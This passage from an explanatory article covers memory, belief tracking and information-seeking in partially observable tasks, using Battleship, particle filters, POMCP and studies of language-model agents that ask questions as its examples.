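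After each shot, the agent receives the shot's location and whether it hit. The program also blocks any square the agent has already tried, so even the agent with no memory wastes no shots on repeats. After a hit, it can fire at a neighbouring square, but if that second shot misses, it no longer has the hit's location.

Tao and colleagues tested three learning algorithms with memory. All of them build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy through trial and error:

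- Recurrent PPO uses a GRU as its memory.
- The λ-discrepancy method adds a second estimate of future reward, calculated over a different time horizon. The two estimates should agree if the memory holds everything relevant, so training tries to reduce the difference between them.
- The third algorithm uses Transformer-XL as its memory.

They first searched for good training settings for each algorithm, then repeated the training 30 times from different random starting points, known as seeds. Repeating the training matters because two runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores.

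In Battleship, as in the other POBAX tasks, all three algorithms beat the agent without memory but fell short of the ceiling. Tao and colleagues present the scores as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals. Every agent received the same basic observations, so the result is good evidence that memory improved play.

The reason the agents with memory fell short is less clear. Tao and colleagues computed the Battleship ceiling directly, without training an agent, as the average score of a policy that calculates where the ships are likely to be. To match it, an agent has to remember its shots and draw the right conclusions from them. A trained agent that saw the grid of past shots would have needed no memory, so its score would have helped separate failures of memory from failures of inference.

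### When an agent that sees less does better

Before building POBAX, Tao and colleagues examined a popular group of tests in which simulated robots learn to move while receiving only the positions or only the velocities of their parts. Surprisingly, in most of these tests, a recurrent agent with some measurements hidden outperformed a memoryless agent that saw the full state. This happened, for example, with the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker when their velocities were hidden.

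The recurrent agent cannot have known more about the state than an agent that saw all of it. Tao and colleagues attribute the result to the type of network, since a recurrent network may be better at learning these movements. Many published comparisons give a recurrent agent and a memoryless agent the same incomplete observations and attribute the difference in performance to memory. On tasks like these, some of that difference may come from the type of network. A fairer test would also train the recurrent network on the full state, to show how much its performance drops when information is hidden.

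POBAX does this only in part. In the rover task and the two robot tasks with hidden positions, the ceiling agents are recurrent, because recurrent networks learned better even with the fuller information, while the floor agents are memoryless. The gap between floor and ceiling in those tasks therefore reflects the type of network as well as the information, which weakens the claim that other factors are roughly equal. Comparing the recurrent agent with the recurrent ceiling avoids this problem.

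Poorly chosen training settings can also hide the benefit of memory. Results on POPGym, an earlier benchmark, suggested that memory did not help in games such as Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to testing methods and training settings, which many earlier studies had left at their defaults. In their experiments, results improved when they widened the network, and also when they trained on more copies of the environment at once while keeping the total amount of experience the same.

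Bhethanabhotla and colleagues later used POBAX to test recurrent networks designed to keep old information from fading. On the rover task with an 11-by-11 grid, their best network scored about twice as high as the GRU. In Battleship and a T-maze with a corridor of 75 squares, three variants of their design finished close to the GRU. The new networks used different training settings, so their memory design may not explain the whole gain on the rover task. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues could not reproduce the original POBAX results on Craftax, a survival game, but they trained for 100 million steps, compared with 500 million for Tao and colleagues.

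### How much memory is enough?

The amount of memory an agent needs depends on which differences in its history still affect its choice. In the T-maze, one bit is enough. In the POBAX version of Battleship, each of the 100 squares is a hit, a miss or untried, and the order of the shots doesn't matter, so the complete record fits in about 159 bits. A window of recent shots would be a poor substitute, because the agent must still avoid a square it missed on its first shot when it takes its last.

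An agent can sometimes succeed using much less than everything it knows. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes a robot that moves steadily towards a wall with two doors, one covering heights from 0 to 1 and the other from 2 to 3. The robot starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and can move up or down by at most one unit per step. It passes a single beacon, which reports its height as exactly one unit too high or too low, but the robot never learns which.

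No reactive policy can guarantee a safe passage, because the robot can use the reading for only one move. But if it remembers one number, it can get through without ever knowing its true height. The robot stores the reading, adjusts it whenever it moves up or down, and steers until the stored number is 1.5. If the beacon read too high, the robot's true height is then 0.5 and it goes through the lower door. If the beacon read too low, its true height is 2.5 and it goes through the upper door.

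Pan and colleagues built a program called Verena that looks for summaries like this automatically. The classical method tracks the agent's whole information set. The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states, and there may be infinitely many when quantities such as height vary continuously. Verena instead analyzes short safe runs to determine what the agent should remember. It then treats the contents of memory as the state of a new game with perfect information, and solves that game to find a policy. On 29 of 30 problems involving robots, drones, landing craft and network traffic, it either found a safe policy or proved that none existed, with a median time of 15.6 seconds.

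The summary still has to preserve the right details. If the robot remembered only that its height was within one unit of the stored number, a stored value of 1.5 could mean any height from 0.5 to 2.5. That range includes the solid wall between the doors, so the robot could no longer be sure of getting through.

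## How does an agent turn what it remembers into beliefs?

A Battleship player who remembers every shot still has to work out what the answers imply about where the ships are. One way is to list the possible states of the hidden part of the game, called hypotheses, and give each a probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, then determines how they should change after each action and observation.

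### The belief update

For a POMDP, Kaelbling and colleagues write the update as

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability the agent gave to state *s* before acting, and *b*′(*s*′) is the probability it gives to state *s*′ after taking action *a* and observing *o*. *T* and *O* are the POMDP's transition and observation functions. The calculation has three steps:

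1. For each state *s*′, add up the chances of arriving there from every state the agent might have been in.
2. Multiply the result by the probability of observing *o* in *s*′. States that made the observation likely gain on states that made it unlikely.
3. Divide by the overall probability of the observation, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

On a three-by-three board, a ship of two squares can lie in 12 positions, six horizontal and six vertical. A computer picks one at random, so each starts with a probability of 1/12. The player fires at the centre and misses. The first step leaves the probabilities unchanged because the ship doesn't move. The second multiplies the probabilities of the four positions that cover the centre by 0 and those of the other eight by 1. Those eight have a combined probability of 8/12, and dividing 1/12 by 8/12 gives each a new probability of 1/8.

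If answers can be wrong, evidence shifts the probabilities but rules out no placement. Suppose the opponent gives the wrong answer one time in ten. After a reported miss at the centre, each placement that covers the centre falls to 1.3%, and each of the others rises to 11.8%. Firing at the centre again, pointless in the ordinary game, would now provide useful evidence.

### Why the belief can replace the history

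The agent computes its new belief from its old belief, its latest action and its latest observation. Because the state has the Markov property, earlier events can affect the new belief only through the old one, so the agent can discard its history after each update.

Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into two parts. A state estimator updates the belief, and a policy chooses an action for each belief. This turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs, and an optimal policy for that MDP is also optimal for the original POMDP. The reward for an action is its average reward over the possible states, weighted by the belief. If the agent's model of the world is correct, its beliefs match the true probabilities, so it can't gain by merely believing that it is in a good state, although Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the reward seems to allow this. Even two states allow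 infinitely many beliefs, so the new MDP is usually much harder to solve than one with few states.

An agent needs to keep track of more than the most probable state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it recorded only the more likely floor, it would have no reason to stop and read a sign on the wall.

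### Four ways to find a ship

The chance of hitting a square is the total probability of the placements that cover it. On the small board, four of the 12 placements cover the centre, three cover each square in the middle of an edge, and two cover each corner. The chances are therefore 1/3, 1/4 and 1/6. The table compares four ways of choosing where to fire.

| How the player chooses a square | Average shots to the first hit |
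|---|---|
| At random, with no memory of earlier shots | 9/2 = 4.5 |
| At random, but never the same square twice | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |
| Always the square most likely to be a hit | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |
| Only the four edge-middle squares | 5/2 = 2.5 |

The ship covers two of the nine squares, so a player without memory hits with probability 2/9 on every shot and needs 4.5 shots on average to get the first hit. A player who remembers its shots and never repeats a square tries the squares in random order. In that order, an average of 7/3 of the seven empty squares come before the first ship square, 7/3 between the two ship squares, and 7/3 after the second. This player therefore misses 7/3 times on average before the first hit and needs 10/3 shots, or about 3.3, to get it.

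The third player starts at the centre. If that misses, every remaining square is covered by two of the eight remaining placements, so they all have a 1/4 chance. If the player breaks ties in reading order, the next shot goes to the top left corner, and further misses lead to the other corners in turn. The centre accounts for four placements and each corner for two, so the average is

(4×1 + 2×2 + 2×3 + 2×4 + 2×5) ÷ 12 = 8/3.

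With the least fortunate way of breaking ties, it is 11/4.

The fourth player uses the fact that every placement covers exactly one edge-middle square. Three placements cover each of these squares, so the average is 3×(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 12 = 5/2. No other plan finds the ship faster on average.

Remembering past shots saves 1.17 shots, and reasoning about placements saves another 0.67. The last 0.17 comes from planning further ahead than the next shot, as the chance of having found the ship after each shot shows:

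| Shots fired | Likeliest square each time | Edge-middle squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/12 | 3/12 |
| 2 | 6/12 | 6/12 |
| 3 | 8/12 | 9/12 |
| 4 | 10/12 | 12/12 |
| 5 | 12/12 | – |

The centre is the single shot most likely to hit, but it shares a possible ship placement with each of the four edge-middle squares, so after a miss there no later shot can test more than two placements. Starting at the centre is therefore worse for finding the ship. Both plans still take 4.5 shots on average to sink it, because a hit on an edge leaves three possible squares for the other half, while a hit on a corner leaves only two.

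The edge-middle plan is a small version of a method that works on the full board. In a 2011 analysis of Battleship on the website DataGenetics, Nick Berry colours the squares like a chessboard. Every ship covers at least one square of each colour, so a player can find every ship by searching only the squares of one colour, which make up half the board.

All these averages are for a ship placed at random. If an opponent chooses where to hide it, the starting probabilities would have to reflect the opponent's likely choices.

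### When the hidden pieces move

In ordinary Battleship, a grid of past hits and misses contains everything in the full history that helps locate the ships, except what the announcements of sunken ships add. Each answer rules out a fixed set of placements, so the order of the answers doesn't affect which placements remain.

This stops being true if the ships can move. Suppose a one-square submarine hides in a row of three squares, A, B and C, and moves to a neighbouring square after every shot. It starts in any of the three with equal probability. A player who fires at A and then B, and misses both times, can reason as follows:

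- After the miss at A, the submarine is at B or C with equal probability.
- It then moves. From C it can only go to B, and from B it goes to A or C.
- After the miss at B, it must be at A or C. Its next move will take it to B, so another shot at B is certain to hit.

Now suppose the player fires at B first and then at A. The miss at B means the submarine is at A or C, so it must move to B. The shot at A therefore misses. The submarine then leaves B, so a third shot at B would also miss. A grid would show misses at A and B in both cases, even though the best next shots are different.

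The agent's own movements can also make uninformative observations useful. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third is its goal, and the other three look identical. At first, the robot is equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west, though it stays where it is if a wall at either end blocks it. If it doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares become 10%, 45%, 0% and 45%. After a second try with the same result, they become 10%, 16.4%, 0% and 73.6%. The robot has observed only that it is not at the goal, but it now has good reason to think it is in the last square, because it would probably have reached the goal by now if it had started in either of the first two.

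### Too many hypotheses to list

On a ten-by-ten board with tens of billions of fleet placements, exact updating is usually too slow. Berry's program instead handles one ship at a time. The five ships have at most 760 positions between them. For every ship still afloat, the program finds each position that fits the known misses and sunken ships, and adds one to the count of every square that position covers. It gives extra weight to positions that pass through an unexplained hit, then fires at the square with the highest count.

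On 100 million random boards, the counting program took a median of 42 shots to sink the fleet. Random firing took 97, and a simpler method that searched squares of one checkerboard colour, then tried the squares around each hit, took 64. Part of the improvement from 64 to 42 comes from the announcements of sunken ships, which only the counting program used.

The counts only approximate a true belief. Adding up the ships separately ignores that two ships cannot overlap, and the extra weight for hits is a rule of thumb. Tao and colleagues cite Berry's analysis for the policy that sets their Battleship ceiling, and they call that policy optimal. But using approximate counts and always firing at the highest one doesn't guarantee optimal play. The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, in which case their trained agents fell further short of it than the learning curves show.

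Another approach is to sample whole fleets. The program places fleets at random, discards any that contradict an answer so far, and counts how many of the remaining fleets cover each square. The tutorial *Playing Battleship with Bayesian Search Theory, Thompson Sampling, and Approximate Bayesian Computation* builds up to this method from a single row, where the player can list every possibility. In a row of five squares, a three-square ship has three possible positions. All three cover the middle square, so averaging them gives that square a hit probability of 1 without a special rule.

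The accuracy of sampling depends on the number of surviving samples, however many fleets are possible. With 1,000 survivors, an estimated hit chance of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is usually accurate enough to pick a good shot. But later in the game, so few fleets fit all the answers that random placement almost never produces one.

### Particle filters

A particle filter reduces this waste by starting from the samples that have survived so far. Each sample, or particle, is one complete hypothesis about the state. In the version that Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, describe, the program keeps a fixed number of particles and updates them after each real action and observation:

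1. It picks a particle at random and simulates the action it has just taken, as if that particle were the true state.
2. If the simulated observation matches the real one, it adds the resulting state to a new collection.
3. It repeats this until the new collection is full.

With 1,200 particles on the three-by-three board, each of the 12 placements starts with about 100. After a miss at the centre, the program leaves out every particle with a ship there, because it produces a simulated hit. The eight surviving placements end up with about 150 particles each, so each placement's share of the particles is close to its exact probability of 1/8.

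This method needs only a simulator of the game, not a table of probabilities, and it handles moving pieces because the simulator moves them. As the number of particles grows, the approximation approaches the true belief.

When the hidden pieces don't move, every new particle is a copy of an old one. In Battleship, after many shots, the collection may contain only a few distinct fleets, and perhaps not the real one. Researchers call this particle deprivation. To counter it, Silver and Veness created new particles by altering existing ones. They swapped two ships of different sizes, replaced a larger ship with two small ones, or moved one to four ships, and kept the result if it was legal.

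### Searching with a belief

Silver and Veness combined their particle filter with Monte Carlo tree search in a program called POMCP. Each simulated game starts from a randomly chosen particle, which the simulator treats as the true state. The program records the results by history, so all the fleets that would have produced the same answers contribute to the same average. If it instead chose a separate move for each fleet, it could fire at ships the real player cannot see.

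At each point in the search, POMCP favours actions with high average results and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. When a simulation goes beyond the existing tree, POMCP finishes it with random moves. After the agent makes a real move and receives an observation, POMCP keeps the matching branch of the tree and discards the rest. The particles that reached that branch during the search become the new belief. Given a correct belief and enough simulations, the search converges on the optimal policy.

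One of the tests was a ten-by-ten Battleship game in which ships could not touch, even diagonally. Silver and Veness put the number of states at about 10¹⁸. On average, POMCP sank the fleet in over 50 fewer shots than random play, and over 25 fewer than a player who fired at random but skipped squares diagonal to a hit. Without a built-in rule to skip those squares, it played almost as well when it could run more simulations, because the ships in its simulated fleets never touched.

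In Battleship, most of the benefit came from the belief. A simpler program with the same kind of particle filter simulated random games after each possible shot, and it did almost as well as the program that also built a search tree. The shots differed only slightly in value, and the simulated results varied too much for deeper search to reliably identify the better shot.

Search helped more in PocMan, a version of Pac-Man in which the player cannot see the whole maze and has to avoid moving ghosts. POMCP averaged 260 points, compared with 130 for the program without a search tree. When Silver and Veness gave both programs some hints about good moves, the scores rose to over 300 and 230, respectively. Looking ahead is more useful in a maze because a wrong turn can have consequences many moves later.

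### Beliefs inside a neural network

All these methods keep explicit beliefs, stored as hypotheses or samples that a person can inspect. A neural network may instead hold an implicit belief in its hidden state, the set of numbers it calculates from what it has seen. Nobody specifies what those numbers should mean, but as training adjusts them to help the agent choose good actions, they may come to reflect what is likely about the hidden part of the game.

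An implicit belief doesn't require anyone to write down the rules or list the hypotheses, and the network can ignore details that don't affect its decisions. An explicit belief can be exact when the rules are known, works without training, and is easier to check when the agent makes a mistake. Designers can also combine the two by training a network to output explicit probabilities, as they have done for the board game Stratego.

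*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) tested a way to improve implicit beliefs in Skyjo, a card game in which each player has a grid of 12 cards that start face down and the lowest total wins. Players don't know even their own face-down cards. Haile built on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and searches within it. Haile's version, SkyNet, also had to predict who would win and where each player would finish. These predictions were meant to make the network retain useful information about the hidden cards. Haile also gave the network labels showing whose prospects it was evaluating, whose turn it was and how many people were playing.

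In 1,000-game matches between the two programs at the same stage of training, SkyNet did worse at first:

| Training iterations | SkyNet's wins against ordinary MuZero |
|---|---|
| 125 | 36.0% |
| 250 | 42.2% |
| 500 | 66.8% |
| 750 | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% |

Haile suggests that the extra predictions competed with the main learning task while data was scarce.

The evidence that SkyNet won because of better beliefs is weak. Haile trained simple linear models to predict facts about the game from the network's internal state and scored them by *R*², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The models scored 0.845 for the number of a player's face-down cards, but only 0.076 for the total value of those cards and 0.168 for the total value of the opponent's. SkyNet still did better than ordinary MuZero, which scored below zero on both totals. But the average Skyjo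 card is worth about 5 points, so the number of face-down cards should already predict much of their total, and a network with a good belief about the hidden cards ought to have scored far higher.

The player labels may explain more of the improvement. When Haile switched them off in the program trained for 1,000 iterations, the program lost 81.1% of its games against the intact version. But it had learned to rely on the labels, so the test doesn't show how well a program trained without them would have played. Haile describes SkyNet as a way of shaping what a network represents and does not claim that it plans with explicit beliefs.

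### Keeping several conclusions in memory

Language-model agents often store written notes, and a note can record a guess as a fact. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets no response from an online service and records that the service has failed. The service may only have been limiting requests temporarily, but an agent that trusts the note will never try again and so never find out. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions with a score for each, and shows the agent all of them when the subject comes up.

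A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When further evidence supports it, BeliefMem raises the score from *p* to

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99, where Δ is the language model's own estimate of the strength of the evidence. With *p* and Δ both at 0.7, the new score is 0.91. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25.

BeliefMem is only loosely Bayesian. The scores of rival conclusions need not add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues call them confidence scores rather than calibrated probabilities. A single contrary observation can also outweigh strong earlier evidence too easily. Under Bayes' rule, an observation three times as likely under a rival hypothesis would reduce a probability of 0.99 to about 0.97, but BeliefMem would reduce it to 0.25. Liao and colleagues accept an approximation because an agent in an open-ended setting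 can't list every possible conclusion in advance.

They tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. They also tried removing parts of the system:

| Version of the memory | ALFWorld tasks completed | LoCoMo score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest conclusion | 28.71% | 22.58 |
| Several conclusions, without scores | 51.77% | 28.50 |
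| Several conclusions, with scores | 59.88% | 42.38 |

Most of the gain on ALFWorld came from keeping alternatives, while the scores mattered more on LoCoMo, where the agent often has to choose between conflicting statements.

The comparison with other memory systems is less decisive. On ALFWorld, the best rival, ReadAgent, completed 54.03% of tasks while storing one conclusion at a time, so the 28.71% in the table understates what that approach can do. BeliefMem scored 59.88% when its memory drew on 1,500 example games, but it scored lower than ReadAgent with 500, 1,000 or 2,000.

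## How does an agent decide what to find out next?

A chess player can see the whole current position. When part of the state is hidden, an action can be worth taking just for what it reveals. A shot in Battleship may damage a ship, and it also narrows down where the ships are. A question to someone who can see the board only provides information. An agent therefore needs a way to compare what different actions might reveal, and to decide when to stop looking and act on what it already believes. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

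### Measuring information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If an agent's belief gives hypothesis *s* the probability *b*(*s*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*b*) = −Σₛ *b*(*s*) log₂ *b*(*s*).

For *N* equally likely hypotheses, this equals log₂ *N*, so halving the number of possibilities removes one bit. On the three-by-three board from the previous section, a two-square ship has 12 equally likely placements, so the player starts with log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits of uncertainty.

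The expected information gain of an action is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Suppose the player may ask whether the ship is horizontal. Either answer leaves six placements, or 2.58 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. A shot at the centre hits with probability 1/3 and leaves four placements (2 bits), or misses with probability 2/3 and leaves eight (3 bits). The expected gain is

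3.585 − (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

When an action has only two possible answers and the answers are always true, the gain depends only on the probability *p* of a "yes" or a hit. It equals

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is 1/2, and falls to zero when the answer is certain.

| Action on the small board | Chance of "yes" or a hit | Expected information gain |
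|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the ship is horizontal | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Fire at the centre | 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| Fire at the middle of an edge | 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| Fire at a corner | 1/6 | 0.65 bits |
| Ask whether the ship covers two squares | 1 | 0 bits |

### Why information is not the whole goal

As long as every square has less than an even chance of containing a ship, the shot most likely to hit is also the most informative, leaving aside announcements of sunken ships. Early in a game, a player can therefore explore and attack with the same shot. Above even odds, a shot becomes less informative as a hit becomes more likely, so exploring and attacking can call for different shots. A shot with a 90% chance of hitting gives only 0.47 bits of information. Once the player knows exactly where a ship lies, the shots that sink it give no information, and an agent that maximised only information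 gain would have no reason to fire them.

Two questions with the same information gain can also differ in how much they improve the next shot. After the player asks whether the ship is horizontal, no square appears in more than two of the six remaining placements, so the best shot still has a 1/3 chance of hitting. If the player instead asks whether the ship covers the middle square of the top or bottom edge, the placements again split six and six. But whichever the answer, three of the remaining six cover the same square, so the best shot has a 1/2 chance. Knowing the ship's orientation helps only after a hit, when it leaves fewer neighbouring squares to try.

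### The questions people ask

Cognitive scientists have used games like Battleship since at least 2009 to study how people look for information. In one dataset from 2017, 40 people saw partly revealed six-by-six boards with three hidden ships and wrote questions to help them find the ships. They could ask any question with a one-word answer. In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) calculated that these questions were worth 1.27 bits of information on average, and the best was worth 3.61. A question can be worth more than 1 bit if it has more than two possible answers, as when a player asks for the location of the red ship's top left corner. Only 3% of the questions were certain to give the player no new information.

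GPT-4's questions about the same boards averaged about half as much, roughly 0.65 bits. The researchers then had the model propose several questions, translated each one into a short program, and ran it on the boards still possible, to measure how well the question divided them. When they picked the best of five proposals, the questions were about as informative as the human ones, though the top 10% to 20% of human questions were still better.

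### Collaborative Battleship

Members of the same group at MIT and Harvard then built a complete game around questions. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes Collaborative Battleship, in which two players work together. The Captain sees only the squares revealed so far and on each turn either fires or asks a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but may answer only "yes" or "no", so the Captain cannot simply ask for the coordinates of every ship. The board is eight squares by eight and hides four ships, each two to five squares long. The Captain may ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots.

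There are about 2³⁰ possible boards, so the Captain would start with around 30 bits of uncertainty if all were equally likely. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can remove at most 15 bits, so the shots have to reveal the rest.

The researchers recruited 42 people online to play in pairs. Each pair played six boards, swapping roles between games, for 126 games in total. Captains asked an average of 8.2 questions and fired an average of 28.3 shots per game. Pairs who asked more questions tended to shoot more accurately, though this may be partly because careful players did both.

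Partners didn't always take questions and answers literally. One Spotter answered "yes" when asked whether the orange ship was vertical, though it was horizontal, and the Captain's next shot hit the green ship. After several misses, another Captain began a question by accusing the Spotter of lying.

### Answering questions

A Captain can learn only as much as the Spotter's answers allow, so the researchers began by testing 15 language models as Spotters. They used 931 questions from the human games whose answers the annotators agreed on. The human Spotters had answered 92.5% correctly. Without writing code, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.8% and GPT-5 92.4%, while GPT-4o-mini scored 52.5%, barely better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored even lower, largely because most of its replies didn't follow the required format.

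About two in five questions needed more than the current board to answer. "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" makes sense only to someone who knows which ship the players were discussing. People handled such questions easily, and the models did not:

| Spotter, answering directly | Questions about the board alone | Questions that depend on earlier dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 86.9% |
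| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.0% | 50.7% |

Accuracy improved when the models wrote a short Python program to work out each answer. Combined with step-by-step reasoning, this added 14.7 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 rose from 75.2% to 90.9%, and Claude Opus 4 scored highest, at 94.4%. The strongest reasoning models gained little or nothing, and o3 did slightly worse.

Code makes the calculation reliable, but the model can still misinterpret the question. In one example from the paper, a Captain asked about undiscovered ships in row E, and the program searched column 5. On questions that depended on earlier dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with code, at 90.6%, but was still below the human score.

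### Three additions to a language model

To help models play as Captain, Grand and colleagues gave them a belief in the form of sampled boards, using a particle method like those in the previous section. The belief had to allow for mistakes by the Spotter. If the Spotter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the expected information gain of a question becomes

*h*(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − *h*(ε).

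Here *p* is the probability that the true answer is "yes", and ε + (1 − 2ε)*p* is the probability that the Captain hears "yes". Subtracting *h*(ε) removes the uncertainty due to the Spotter's errors, which carries no information about the board. The researchers set ε to 0.1, so no question can yield more than 0.531 bits. On the small board, the question about the ship's orientation would yield that amount instead of 1 bit.

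They used the belief in three ways, which they could switch on separately:

- **Questions.** The model proposes up to ten questions. A program translates them into code, runs them on the sampled boards and chooses the one with the highest expected information gain.
- **Shots.** The program, not the model, chooses where to fire, always picking the square most likely to contain a ship.
- **Asking or shooting.** The program takes the best question and finds the best shot after each possible answer. It asks the question if the average hit chance of those later shots, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the hit chance of the best shot now.

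On the small board with a truthful Spotter, an agent using the last rule would not ask the question about orientation, because 0.95 × 1/3 is less than 1/3. It would ask the question about the top and bottom edges, because 0.95 × 1/2 is more than 1/3.

### Better questions or better use of the answers?

Three models played Captain in 54 games for each combination of additions, always with GPT-5 as Spotter. The main measure was a targeting score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. (It is the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1.)

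| Captain | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| With better questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| With belief-based shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| With both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| With both and the rule for asking or shooting | 0.764 | 0.782 | Not tested |

Better questions alone barely improved the models' targeting. Llama 4 Scout, a small model from Meta, gained nearly twice as much information per question, up from 0.242 to 0.469 bits. Its share of redundant questions, whose answers could reveal nothing, fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. Yet its targeting score rose by only 0.026. GPT-4o's redundant questions fell from 14.6% to 1.2%, with a similarly small effect on its score. Both models were receiving useful answers and then firing at the wrong squares. When the program chose the shots, Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 0.318,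 even though its questions were almost as poor as before.

Much of that increase did not depend on questions. A program that asked none and fired at the likeliest square given the hits and misses so far scored 0.614. People, who asked about eight questions per game, scored 0.615. Llama 4 Scout's own questions account for at most the rise from 0.614 to 0.685, and better questions raised the score to 0.741. Good questions therefore helped this model about twice as much once a program was using the answers properly.

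Grand and colleagues also compared Captains that played the same board, counting the one that sank the fleet in fewer shots as the winner. Llama 4 Scout alone beat people 8% of the time and never beat GPT-5. With all three additions, it beat people 83% of the time and GPT-5 67% of the time, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

These comparisons count shots but not questions, because players can ask up to 15 questions without using a turn. The improved Llama 4 Scout asked nearly all of them, averaging 21.0 shots and 15.0 questions, while GPT-5 on its own averaged 22.8 shots and 8.0 questions. If every question used a turn, GPT-5 would have finished in about 31 turns and Llama 4 Scout in 36, about level with people. The rule for deciding whether to ask or shoot spread the questions through the game, whereas the weaker models had tended to ask them all at the start. But it also raised the number of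 questions, from 11.6 to 15.0 for GPT-4o, so better timing may not explain all of the improvement.

GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the additions. Its questions already provided 0.470 bits of information on average, and only 0.2% were redundant, so it may have been doing something similar in its own reasoning. In *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026), an article from MIT's computer science department (EECS), study coauthor Valerio Pepe says that GPT-5 gets "a hair better" with these methods and that expert players are still hard for any of the models to beat. The study did not require its human players to have any experience of Battleship. The three Captains date from 2024 and 2025, and judging by GPT-5, newer models may benefit even less.

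### Guess Who?

The researchers repeated the experiment with *Guess Who?*, in which a player identifies a hidden character by asking about features such as hats and hair colour. They increased the number of characters from 24 to 100 and allowed eight questions and then one guess. Identifying one of 100 characters takes 6.64 bits of information, so eight well-chosen questions could be enough if the answers are truthful. Each Captain played 60 games under each condition.

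| Player | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| With better questions | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| With a belief-based guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| With both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

In *Guess Who?*, better questions alone made a clear difference, and for GPT-4o they helped at least as much as a better final guess. This is probably because a *Guess Who?* player learns only from questions, while a Battleship player also learns from every shot. Better questions alone may therefore have had a weak effect in Battleship partly because of how that game works. In both games, though, the models did best when a program handled both the questions and the inference.

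### Having the information without using it

Other experiments have found the same gap between collecting answers and drawing conclusions from them. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had models identify one of 40 large cities (5.32 bits) with up to 30 yes-or-no questions. With its reasoning mode off and no list of the remaining cities, Qwen3-8B gathered 4.95 bits on average, nearly enough to single out the city, but won only 8% of its games. It won 77% when it could see the list, and 94% when it reasoned before each question without the list. Llama 3.1 8B won 81% with neither the list nor explicit reasoning, so a model can keep track of the remaining cities without reasoning explicitly.

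In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) looked more closely at what such models lack. They wrote a Bayesian program that keeps a belief and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate it. One version of the model learned only the program's questions and final answers. Another also learned to write down the program's beliefs, or the working behind them, before each move.

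| Task | Original model | Copies questions and answers | Also writes beliefs | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a secret word: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Recommend a user's favourite of 40 films | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Work out three hidden circuits | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |

Li and colleagues investigated why the model that copied only questions and answers recommended films so poorly. They first gave it the program's questions and the users' replies, but its recommendations hardly improved. They then kept the model's original questions and used an ideal calculation to choose the film, which recovered much of the program's success. This showed that the model's questions were good enough, but it could not work out users' tastes from the replies. Writing beliefs made little difference in the circuit task, where the answers to the questions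 provide most of the solution.

The training taught a procedure for each task rather than a general skill. When Li and colleagues trained the model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did no better than the original model.

### When nobody can list the possibilities

The Battleship program depends on a hand-written model of the game that can generate legal boards and check any question against them. Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* notes that chemical and biological samples are much harder to interpret than a Battleship board. Outside games, an agent may have no complete list of hypotheses and no reliable way to work out what each one predicts.

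Language models can supply both. *BED-LLM* (2025) has the model propose hypotheses and filters out those that conflict with the answers so far. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applies the same idea to hypotheses written in words or code and uses them to choose questions for a shopping assistant to ask.

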